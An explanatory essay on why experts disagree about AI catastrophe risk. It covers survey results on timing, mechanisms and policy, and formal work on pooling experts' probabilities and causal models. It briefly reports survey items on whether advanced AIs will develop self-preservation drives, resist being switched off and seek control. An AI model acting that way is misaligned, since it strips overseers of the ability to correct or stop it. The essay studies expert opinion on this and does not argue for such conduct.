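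Timing explains a good deal of the gap. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The organisers also asked when at least one of the six bad outcomes in the table would happen:

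| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' estimates over a thousand years differ by only ten percentage points. Comparing only their estimates for 2100 makes them seem to disagree much more than they do about where AI eventually leads, though nobody has a record of forecasting accurately over centuries.

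One sceptic was untroubled by disagreement about the size of the risk alone, writing that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance because both were "too damn high". Disagreement about timing matters more because it can change the policy multipliers. Even if two people fear the same mechanism, one who expects the danger in the 2040s may think that a few years' delay would give safety research enough time to catch up, while one who expects most of it after 2100 has less reason to think that a pause now would make much difference.

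The headline estimates also reflected different forecasts of what people would do. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance, and the median concerned participant 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of cost, coordinated decisions or some other reason. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them cited governments and the public taking the danger more seriously. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because they thought a slowdown in AI research had become more likely.

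A sceptic called James wrote that a low forecast was justified partly by the high forecasts of safety researchers, whose worry makes precautions more likely. If James is right, a government that averaged the low and high forecasts and then took fewer precautions would weaken the case for the low one.

### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

The collaboration's groups were small and hand-picked. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader sample, mainly people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email responded, and the final sample was 111. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

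Field asked respondents how strongly they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Many of the answers were correlated, and Field describes two worldviews. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other camp sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

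| Statement | Agree, all respondents | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
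| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The safety researchers differ most from other respondents on the off switch and on whether the risks are overstated. Their averages need caution, however, because each is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions.

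Field also asked when humanity should build AGI, so this is one of the few surveys to record both beliefs about control and a policy preference from the same people. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about the off switch 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. This fits the idea that people's policy views follow from what they think could go wrong. But Field measured only a correlation, and people who want AGI for its benefits might also be more inclined to believe that an off switch would work.

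The survey mainly shows disagreement about the size of one risk, loss of control. None of the nine statements is about terrorists, dictators or rival states, so a respondent from the tool camp might fear those most or fear nothing. The free-text answers that Field reprints suggest both types exist. One respondent thought the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations were overtaking it. A third thought the top misconception was that AI would eventually destroy humans.

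Field argues that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But existing worry about AI could also lead people to read about safety. Respondents' views hardly changed after Field gave them a short passage about AI to read, which in most cases warned of its dangers.

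### What AI safety leaders want more of

Even people who work full-time on preventing AI catastrophe disagree about which danger needs more attention. In February 2026, 59 people invited to the Centre for Effective Altruism's small summit for existential-risk leaders answered a survey and agreed to share their responses. Their median probability for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine respondents said 70% or more.

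The experts did not all have the same event in mind. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely, and not necessarily bad. Another thought most of the risk came from indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risks should put more or less into various problems at the margin, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents most clearly wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, which averaged +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted more or much more. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, which looks like near-indifference.

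That average concealed a split. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. AGI here meant AI able to automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. A funder who saw only the −0.14 might leave the budget roughly as it was, which would suit neither group. The disagreement seems to be mainly about timing, since both groups were judging the same mechanism. Timing had much less to do with their headline estimates, as the correlation between the year they expected AGI and the risk they assigned was −0.25, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

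The demand for work on human takeover is weaker evidence about mechanisms than it first appears. Someone can want more work on a danger because it is neglected, even if they think another danger is more probable. One respondent reported answering mainly according to which issues seemed most neglected. Critics of the survey also pointed out that the question was ambiguous. Some people may have voted to expand work on everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem meant less for another. People who assumed a fixed budget could have given misaligned AI a negative score even if they considered it the greatest danger.

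The critics also objected that the organisers had invited people who broadly shared one outlook and, before the event, had featured several memos arguing for more attention to human takeover. One critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that these effects existed but thought they were small, because many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and other attendees had upvoted several of the memos on their merits. The summit probably underrepresented campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, so the full range of opinion is likely to be wider.

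Human takeover using AI could also come from one's own government, not just a hostile state. One respondent wanted less spending on countering AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on countering authoritarian takeover, because those agencies were a likely source of it. Racing ahead of China might reassure someone who feared a Chinese takeover, but it would increase the risk that worried this respondent. Even a survey that asked for the probability of "human takeover" could therefore combine people who want opposite policies.

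### Ratings of 24 separate risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is the largest recent study to ask about AI risks one by one. In late 2025, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions using the Delphi method, which aims to clarify where experts agree and disagree. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts' average estimate of the chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, if organisations added no new protections.

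Each figure is a separate probability rather than a share of one headline estimate, so the 18 risks alone can add up to more than 180%. They can all exceed 10% because several catastrophes could happen and one event could involve several risks, as when a cyberattack also concentrates power. The threshold for a catastrophe is also far lower than in most p(doom) surveys. A million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms, would each count.

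The results show that experts as a group see many routes to serious harm, but not whether individual experts rank those routes differently, because the published figure for each risk is an average. If one expert gave cyberattacks 5% and the centralization of power 25%, and another gave the reverse, the averages would be the same as if both had given each risk 15%.

The experts also judged the risks under a second scenario of cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks, which MIT Sloan calls "pragmatic mitigation". These judgments link risk to policy more closely than a headline estimate does. But the scenario doesn't involve a choice between a pause and a race, so the judgments don't show whether experts who fear different mechanisms would choose differently.

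### Mechanism and policy in the same people

None of these studies fully tested the premise, because none asked each expert to divide the risk among mechanisms and then choose between policies. Field's survey recorded a policy preference but covered only one mechanism. The summit survey recorded experts' priorities for several mechanisms but not the probabilities they assigned to each.

The adversarial collaboration came closest, since its participants estimated the chances of separate outcomes and also said how a pause would affect their overall estimates of catastrophe. In the hypothetical pause, enforced international agreements would have stopped research on AI capabilities for at least six months by 2030. Of the eight concerned participants who answered, seven would have been less worried and one would have been just as worried. Of the nine sceptics, two would have been less worried,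 two more worried, and five just as worried. The median sceptic's estimate would have fallen from 0.1% to 0.09%.

These answers give little support to the idea that a pause divides experts into opposing camps. Only two of the 17 expected more risk with a pause than without one, and most of the sceptics thought it would make no difference. However, the question was about an enforced international pause, which gives a rival much less chance to get ahead than a halt by one country would. It also used the narrow definition of existential catastrophe, so a participant who thought a pause would help a dictator had no reason to report a higher risk unless they expected the dictatorship to lead to extinction or collapse.

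Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants judged each event partly as a sign of what else must have happened, not only by its effects. Governments might agree to a pause only after a frightening accident, in which case news of the pause would be alarming even if the pause itself made everyone safer. The published results give only group medians for the separate outcomes, so we can't tell whether the two sceptics who would have been more worried were the ones who feared human misuse most.

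## What averaging does to beliefs about causes

Statisticians, philosophers and economists have long studied how a group should combine its members' probabilities, usually without AI in mind. Some of them ask whether the combined probabilities preserve the members' beliefs about causes. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) use the example of an aid agency that asks several experts about the risk of famine in a region. The experts have views on rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine, and the agency has to combine them into one set of probabilities.

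### Two conditions that force averaging

Suppose the agency wants its pooling rule to meet two conditions. The first, *event-wise independence*, requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities the experts give that event. The second, *zero preservation*, requires the pooled probability of an event to be zero if every expert gives it zero probability.

Both conditions look harmless, but linear pooling is the only rule that meets them. For every event X,

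P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X)

where Pᵢ(X) is expert i's probability. The weights are never negative, add up to one and are the same for every event. Bradley and colleagues credit this theorem to Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and to McConway in 1981.

The theorem applies only if the events form an algebra, which means that "not X" and "X or Y" are on the list whenever X and Y are. The list must also contain at least three events besides the impossible one and the certain one. In effect, there must be at least three mutually exclusive outcomes. If the agency asks only whether there will be a famine, the theorem does not apply, and other methods, such as the median, also meet both conditions.

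We can see why a third outcome matters by splitting famine into two kinds, famine from drought and famine from war. Let x be the list of the experts' probabilities for a drought famine and y the list for a war famine. The pooled probability of a famine of either kind must be the sum of the two pooled probabilities. By event-wise independence each pooled probability is a function of its own list, so

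f_either(x + y) = f_drought(x) + f_war(y)

By zero preservation, each function is zero when its list is all zeros. Setting y to zero then shows that f_either and f_drought are the same function, and setting x to zero shows that f_either and f_war are too. So all three are a single function f with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and the only such functions that stay between 0 and 1 are weighted sums.

The medians for separate causes may not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three experts put the chance of a famine caused by drought at 30%, 0% and 10%, and the chance of one caused by war at 0%, 30% and 10%. The median for each cause is 10%, and these add up to 20%. But the experts' totals are 30%, 30% and 20%, with a median of 30%.

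Event-wise independence keeps experts' beliefs about causes out of the pooling calculation. The experts can use their views on crops and conflict to estimate the probability of famine, but the agency cannot use those views when it pools the estimates. This is why the two invented panels, which had opposite fears but gave the same headline estimates, had the same average.

Linear pooling also requires each expert's weight to stay the same across questions, which Bradley and colleagues call "quite unsatisfactory". An agency might reasonably want to give a climatologist more weight on rainfall and a political scientist more weight on conflict.

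### How agreed independence disappears

Two events are *independent* if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities, so learning whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the other. People's beliefs about causes often shape which events they treat as independent. For example, someone who thinks that drought and political instability neither affect each other nor share a cause will normally treat them as independent. Bradley and colleagues think that pooling experts' probabilities should at least preserve independence when all the experts accept it for causal reasons.

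Linear pooling does not preserve it. In their example, two experts agree that famine results from drought combined with political instability, and that the two are independent in the short term. They disagree about how likely each one is. Write d₁ and d₂ for their probabilities of drought, and i₁ and i₂ for their probabilities of instability. An equally weighted average puts drought at (d₁ + d₂)/2, instability at (i₁ + i₂)/2 and the combination at (d₁i₁ + d₂i₂)/2. Independence therefore survives only if

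(d₁i₁ + d₂i₂)/2 = (d₁ + d₂)/2 × (i₁ + i₂)/2

Multiplying both sides by 4 and collecting terms reduces this to

(d₁ − d₂)(i₁ − i₂) = 0

So the experts must agree exactly on the probability of drought or on the probability of instability. Unequal weights do not remove this requirement. With weights w and 1 − w, the pooled probability of the combination differs from the product of the pooled probabilities by w(1 − w)(d₁ − d₂)(i₁ − i₂). This is zero only if the experts agree on one of the two probabilities or if one expert has all the weight.

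With moderate disagreement the difference is small. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example in which one person assigns two independent events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another assigns them 0.8 and 0.6. The averages are 0.65 and 0.55, whose product is 0.3575, while the average probability that both events happen is 0.365.

### When 9% becomes 25%

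Sharper disagreement has a much larger effect. Take an example with invented numbers, in which a famine occurs only if the harvest fails and relief supplies also fail to arrive, and the two failures are independent. A "harvest pessimist" puts the chance of a failed harvest at 90% and the chance that relief fails at 10%. A "relief pessimist" reverses the figures. The agency can afford either irrigation, which would cut the chance of a failed harvest by five percentage points, or extra trucks, which would cut the chance that relief fails by the same amount.

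| | Harvest fails | Relief fails | Famine | Famine with irrigation | Famine with trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest pessimist | 90% | 10% | 9% | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| Relief pessimist | 10% | 90% | 9% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% | 9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Averaged steps, multiplied | 50% | 50% | 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

Both experts put the risk of famine at 9%, but they would choose different measures. The harvest pessimist would buy trucks and the relief pessimist would pay for irrigation, because each expects that choice to halve the risk. Neither way of averaging gives the agency any reason to prefer one measure to the other. The conflict depends on each measure lowering the probability of the failure it addresses by a fixed number of percentage points. If each measure halved that probability instead, both experts would be indifferent between them.

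An analyst who averages the experts' probabilities for each step and then multiplies the averages gets 25%, nearly three times the figure both experts accept. Step-by-step estimates of AI risk can go wrong in the same way.

Averaging the experts' complete beliefs keeps the 9%, but only by making the two failures correlated. The averaged beliefs put a failed harvest at 50% and both failures together at 9%, so the chance that relief fails, given a failed harvest, is 0.09/0.50 = 18%, compared with 50% when the harvest's outcome is unknown. Neither expert thinks that either failure affects the other, but a planner who read these figures as causal would conclude that a bad harvest helps the trucks get through.

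*Logarithmic pooling* has the opposite fault. With two equally weighted experts, it multiplies their probabilities for each complete combination of events, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to one. For a single yes-or-no event, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their odds. Pennock and Wellman note that logarithmic pooling always preserves independence when there are only two events. In the famine example, it gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 25%. The failures remain independent, but the risk of famine becomes 25%, although both experts put it at 9%.

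Logarithmic pooling can also destroy the independence of two events once a model includes an effect of both. Suppose two experts agree that drought and instability are independent and that each has a 50% chance. If both occur, one expert gives famine a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. They agree about famine in every other case. Logarithmic pooling then lowers the chance of drought and instability occurring together from 25% to 16.7%, only because the experts disagree about the consequences. The pooled chances of drought and instability are 44.4% each. Their product is 19.8% rather than 16.7%, so the two events are no longer independent.

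### Whether the loss matters

Many other rules have the same problem. Pennock and Wellman report a proof by Genest and Wagner that, with five or more possible states of the world, no acceptable rule preserves every independence on which the experts agree. A rule is acceptable in this sense if it does not simply copy one expert, and if the relative probability it gives two states depends only on the probabilities the experts give those two states. Genest and Wagner concluded that it is unreasonable to require a rule to preserve independence.

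A bent coin illustrates why they may be right. One person thinks it lands heads 90% of the time, another thinks 10%, and both regard the tosses as independent. An observer who doesn't know whom to believe should not treat the tosses as independent, because a head on the first toss is evidence for the person who said 90%. That head raises the observer's probability of a second head from 50% to 82%. Linear pooling gives the same figures. The 18% in the famine example arises the same way, because a failed harvest suggests that the harvest pessimist was right, and the harvest pessimist expects relief to arrive.

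Some agreement on independence is also accidental. Three people might all regard X and Y as independent once they know Z, one because X causes Y through Z, another because Y causes X through Z, and the third because X, Y and Z are unrelated. A rule that preserves every independence they agree on must preserve this one too, even though they disagree about the reason for it. Pennock and Wellman add that this requirement also covers strange compound events that no modeller would care about.

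Bradley and colleagues accept part of this reply. They would give up accidental independence but keep independence that rests on a shared view of causes. Wagner (2009) also takes a middle position in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*. With few exceptions, a group that gives all its members equal weight cannot preserve every independence they agree on, so he proposes methods that preserve common cases of "epistemically significant" independence.

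A forecaster should use the link between harvest and relief in the pooled probabilities, because it is sound evidence about which expert to trust. But the link doesn't show what an intervention would do, since irrigating fields doesn't affect the trucks.

### Causes first, probabilities second

Bradley and colleagues propose combining the experts' views in two stages. Each expert draws a graph with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. The agency first combines these graphs into one. Then it pools the experts' probabilities for each variable given its direct causes, and multiplies the results.

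Suppose the combined graph has arrows from rainfall to crop yield, from crop yield to political conflict, and from both crop yield and conflict to famine. The experts then estimate how likely a poor crop is after low rainfall, how likely conflict is after a poor crop, and so on. If each variable has two possible values, each expert supplies nine probabilities, instead of the 15 needed to cover every combination of values. The agency can also give an expert more weight on some variables than on others. The result keeps any independence that follows from the combined graph, because the method builds it in.

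However, the method does not prevent the jump from 9% to 25%. The harvest pessimist and the relief pessimist agree about causes and would draw the same graph, so the agency would pool their estimates for each failure separately, get 50% for both, and multiply. The result would be 25%, even though both experts put the risk at 9%.

In a related result, Pennock and Wellman proved that essentially no pooling rule can both work separately on each table of conditional probabilities and depend only on the experts' underlying probabilities. This is because we can break the same probabilities down in different orders, such as rainfall first or crop yield first, and averaging the parts can give a different answer for each order. The two-stage method takes its order from the causal graph, so its result depends on the graph as well as the probabilities.

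Combining the graphs is difficult too. Bradley and colleagues consider four conditions:

- The rule accepts any set of graphs without loops.
- The combined graph never contains a loop.
- Whether an arrow appears depends only on the experts' views about that arrow, and the rule does not favour including arrows over leaving them out, or the reverse.
- No single expert always determines the result.

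With three or more variables, no rule meets all four. For example, suppose three experts vote on each arrow and the majority decides. One expert thinks poor crops cause famine and famine causes conflict. Another thinks famine causes conflict and conflict causes poor crops. The third thinks conflict causes poor crops and poor crops cause famine. Each arrow gets two of the three votes, so the majority's graph runs in a circle from crops to famine to conflict and back to crops, although no expert's graph does.

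If the experts agree on the order of events, and that causes come before effects, no loop can form whatever the voting threshold. Otherwise, the agency could demand a large majority for each arrow. With m variables, loops are impossible if an arrow needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the experts, which is more than three-quarters in the four-variable famine example. But when experts disagree widely, few arrows get that much support. The agency could also decide on the arrows one at a time and rule out any that would complete a loop, but then whoever sets the order can influence the result. Or it could use a graph drawn by one trusted expert and pool only the experts' probabilities.

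Voting arrow by arrow can also fail when experts fear the same disaster by different routes. Suppose everyone thinks that one event leads to another, but each expert believes in a different intermediate step. Each arrow then gets only a few votes, so the combined graph may contain no arrows at all, even though everyone agrees that the first event leads to the second. Bradley and colleagues offer no concrete remedy for this.

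An expert who rejects the combined graph may also be unsure how to answer the agency's later questions. If the agency asks how likely conflict is given a poor crop, an expert who sees no causal link between the two could report how strongly a poor crop would indicate conflict, how likely conflict would be if somebody destroyed the crop, or how likely it would be if the graph were correct. These answers can differ, and Bradley and colleagues leave the third as a problem for future research.

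### Choosing an intervention from several causal models

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, in *Combining Experts’ Causal Judgments*, consider a policymaker who wants to know which intervention would prevent an undesirable outcome. Each expert supplies a causal model, with a list of variables and a set of equations that calculate each variable's value from the values of its causes. An intervention sets one or more variables to chosen values. It must prevent the outcome and include no unnecessary changes.

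The policymaker can merge two models if they are compatible. Roughly, for every variable that both models explain, one model must describe its causes in at least as much detail as the other. Both models must also give the variable the same value whenever we set the other shared variables to the same values. The merged model uses each equation from the more detailed account.

One of their examples comes from criminology. In one expert's model, an arrest policy affects domestic violence, violence affects whether the victim calls the police, and the call affects whether there is an arrest. In another expert's model, violence leads directly to arrest, and arrest leads to formal and informal sanctions that affect repeat violence. If the equations fit, the two models can be merged, without averaging, into one that runs from arrest policy to repeat violence, with the victim's call in the middle.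 Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging compatible models never creates a loop and keeps every causal path between variables in the original models.

When models are incompatible, the policymaker keeps them separate and gives each a probability. In a version of the famine example, expert 1 thinks that political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields, while expert 2 thinks that it causes famine directly. These models are incompatible because, if we hold crop yields fixed, conflict still affects famine in expert 2's model but not in expert 1's. Expert 3 agrees with expert 2 but adds government corruption as a cause of conflict, so the models of experts 2 and 3 can be merged.

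Suppose the policymaker is 40% confident in expert 1, 60% in expert 2 and 50% in expert 3, and treats their chances of being right as independent. Since incompatible experts cannot both be right, four cases remain in which at least one expert is right. The probabilities of these cases add up to 0.56, and dividing each by 0.56 makes them add up to one.

| Who is right | Raw probability | After rescaling |
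|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

The policymaker finds the probability that an intervention works by adding up the probabilities of the cases in which it works. An anti-corruption campaign can work only if expert 3 is right, so its chance of success is at most 54%.

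Alrajeh and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem by dropping the requirement of neutrality between including and omitting an arrow, which they consider unreasonable. When two models contain the same pair of variables, the merged model has an arrow between them only if both originals do. The method is demanding because experts have to provide full equations, not just a graph. The number of cases can also double with each extra expert, though Alrajeh and colleagues expect policymakers to consult only a few. The assumption that experts are right or wrong independently of one another is also doubtful when they read the same research.

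### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Experts can also agree on what to do without agreeing why. Suppose the agency could replace the present risk of famine with an evacuation plan that carries a fixed 15% risk of an equally deadly disaster. The harvest pessimist and the relief pessimist would both reject the plan, because each puts the present risk at 9%. An analyst who averaged their estimates for each step and then multiplied the averages would put the present risk at 25% and recommend the plan that both experts reject.

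Economists disagree about whether the agency should defer to such agreement. According to the *Pareto principle*, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which dates from 1997, objects that the principle applies whether or not people share their reasons. Mongin calls agreement without shared reasons *spurious unanimity*.

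Mongin's main example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in a flood of foreign goods and end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect only a little extra trade, which would make life more convenient without changing their traditions. Everyone favours the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a case for funding it, because a preference alone is not a reason and the reasons behind these preferences contradict each other. The organisation may still decide to fund the bridge, but it would have to judge for itself which group is right.

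The arithmetic is simple. Suppose option a brings outcome c if event E happens and outcome c′ if it does not, and option b does the reverse. For someone who gives E a probability P and values the outcomes at U(c) and U(c′), the advantage of a over b is

(2P − 1) × (U(c) − U(c′))

If one person thinks that E is likely and prefers c, both factors are positive, and so is their product. If another thinks that E is unlikely and prefers c′, both factors are negative, so their product is again positive. Both people therefore choose a, even though they disagree about whether E is likely and whether c is better than c′.

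Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Fighting is worth p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5 to a man who gives himself a probability p of winning, so he prefers to fight if p exceeds about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both want the duel. They cannot both be right, and if each thought the odds were even, fighting would be worth −2 to both. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, but they don't argue that society should ban it.

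Metschl's *Agents in Discord* describes a case in which averaging overturns a unanimous choice. Alice and Bob must choose between x and y, whose values depend on whether the true state is s₁ or s₂. Alice gives s₁ a probability of 0.2, and Bob gives it 0.7.

| | x in s₁ | x in s₂ | y in s₁ | y in s₂ | Expected value of x | Expected value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
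| Bob | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Averaged beliefs and values | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Both prefer y. But if we average their probabilities (to 0.45) and their values separately, x scores 6 and y scores 4.45. If we instead average their final evaluations, x scores 4.25 and y scores 5.95. As with the 9% and the 25%, the average of the products differs from the product of the averages.

Metschl adapted the case from Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who imagined a panel of experts advising a neutral decision-maker. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Raiffa thought that averaging the experts' beliefs and values separately was the correct procedure, even though the result could go against the whole panel's advice.

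More general theorems show that the conflict extends beyond simple averages. Suppose society has one set of probabilities and one set of values, maximises expected value, and always respects unanimous preferences. According to Metschl's summary, if people's beliefs and values are diverse enough, society has to adopt either one person's beliefs or one person's values.

Gilboa and colleagues avoid this problem by weakening the Pareto principle. Their version requires society to share a unanimous indifference between two options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that society meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of the individuals' probabilities and its values are a linear combination of their values. A principle that excludes agreement based on conflicting beliefs therefore also leads to linear pooling.

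Even agreement on a probability can mislead, as an urn example in Mongin shows. Suppose 10% of the balls are white, and two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer asks both how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew one. Someone who drew a black ball will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, both must have drawn white, so the total is certainly even, but linear pooling still gives 10%. The two people would correct the mistake if they heard each other's answers, so the example is mainly evidence against pooling the opinions of people who have not talked. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to the weakened Pareto principle, which can bind society to preferences that everyone would drop after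 sharing their private information.

### The case for respecting such agreement

Overruling everybody can look as wrong as permitting the duel. *Utilitarianism with Prior Heterogeneity* (Billot and Vergopoulos, 2014) describes a father who can pay either for a three-year degree for each of his two children or for an eight-year PhD for whichever child does better in the next school test. A three-year degree is worth 3 to each child. The PhD is worth 8 to the child who gets it, and the other gets nothing. Each child thinks they have a one-in-three chance of winning, so each values the PhD plan at 8/3, about 2.7, and prefers the three-year degrees.

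A father who cares equally about the children and uses a single set of probabilities will overrule them. One child is certain to get the PhD, so the PhD plan has an average value of 4 whatever the test result, compared with 3 for the shared plan. Billot and Vergopoulos find this choice as counterintuitive as the duel. They propose that society evaluate each option for each person using that person's own beliefs, then take a weighted average of the results. Under this rule, the PhD plan is worth 2.7 and the shared plan is still worth 3, so the father pays for two degrees. They show that the rule is consistent with a form of expected-value reasoning in which society's probabilities are about what each person believes will happen. The rule would also choose y for Alice and Bob if they had equal weight, but it would permit the duel with the values given by Gilboa and colleagues.

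Metschl is also reluctant to dismiss unanimity, because people may insist on a choice they all support even when they know their reasons conflict. Metschl also doubts that the duel is a good model for a panel of experts. Society can form its own opinion of a duel, but Raiffa's decision-maker has no opinion apart from the panel's and so has less standing to overrule it.

Others would respect unanimity only if it passes a test. Isaac Levi's test, as Metschl explains it, is whether people would keep their preference after adopting one another's beliefs. Alice and Bob fail because each would then prefer x. With Bob's probabilities, Alice would value x at 7.9 and y at 2.5, and with Alice's probabilities, Bob would value x at 7.6 and y at 3.4. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) requires that some shared belief could justify everyone's preference. The duellists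 fail this test because no single probability gives both men a better than 83% chance of winning. Alice and Bob fail it too, since Alice prefers y only if s₁ has a probability below 25% and Bob only if it is above 50%. The pessimistic children also fail it, although their case is supposed to show that society should respect unanimity.

The harvest and relief pessimists, by contrast, both want to avoid a famine, and any shared belief that put the present risk below 15% would justify rejecting the evacuation plan. If experts on AI catastrophe likewise differ only in their beliefs, and all of them think a policy lowers the total risk, their average risk estimate will be lower under that policy, even if they disagree about why. Their agreement may not last, though. Two experts might both support a six-month pause, one expecting safety research to catch up in that time and the other hoping to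 make the pause permanent, and they would disagree about what to do when it ended.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, extend the problem to people who are unsure of their own probabilities. They assume that each person considers a range of probabilities plausible, and ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well at every probability in that range. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for each state.

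If the probability of her good state is 80%, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, so she won't declare the status quo at least as good. Bob refuses for the same reason, except that his good state is the opposite one. If society respects their shared refusal, it can't declare the status quo at least as good either. But the reform's average value to the two of them is −20 in both states, so if they are weighted equally, the status quo is better whatever the probabilities are. Their unanimity is spurious even though they have the same range of beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a society that respects every such shared refusal must in most cases adopt one person's values and ignore everyone else's.

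Respecting shared refusals only where people's values do not conflict avoids this result. Society must then consider every combination of the individuals' plausible beliefs. If Ann and Bob both find every probability from 20% to 80% plausible, society must keep the whole range and cannot replace it with 50%.

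## Asking for the risk in parts

Averages leave out experts' reasons partly because surveys ask for a single number. A *decomposed estimate* gives the risk in parts. An expert can divide the risk by mechanism, into shares that add up to the overall estimate, or divide an argument for catastrophe into steps whose probabilities are multiplied together. A government learns more from either kind than from an overall estimate alone, although careless averaging of the parts can lose the extra information.

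### Splitting by mechanism

The two invented panels have the same average headline estimate but different average risk shares. Loss of control makes up most of the average risk in Panel One, and a rival's seizure of power makes up most of it in Panel Two. Applying the multipliers to the average shares therefore favours a pause in Panel One and racing in Panel Two. Averaging the experts' own estimates under each policy favours the same choices.

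The two methods give the same result because both experts accept the same multipliers. If everyone's share is multiplied by the same number, we can average before or after multiplying. A government could therefore get the shares from AI researchers and the multipliers from people who study arms control or the Chinese chip industry.

This no longer works when the experts also disagree about the multipliers. Suppose expert X assigns 28 points to loss of control and thinks a pause would not change that, perhaps because secret projects would continue. Expert Y assigns it 2 points and thinks a pause would cut them to 0.4.

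| | Loss of control now | Multiplier for a pause | Loss of control under a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 28% | 1 | 28% |
| Expert Y | 2% | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Average | 15% | 0.6 | 14.2% |

An analyst who averages the shares and the multipliers separately will predict a fall from 15% to 15 × 0.6 = 9%. The experts' own answers average 14.2%, so between them they expect almost no improvement. The analyst has applied some of Y's optimism about a pause to X's much larger risk. In general, if r is an expert's share and m is the same expert's multiplier,

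average of (r × m) = (average r × average m) + covariance of r and m

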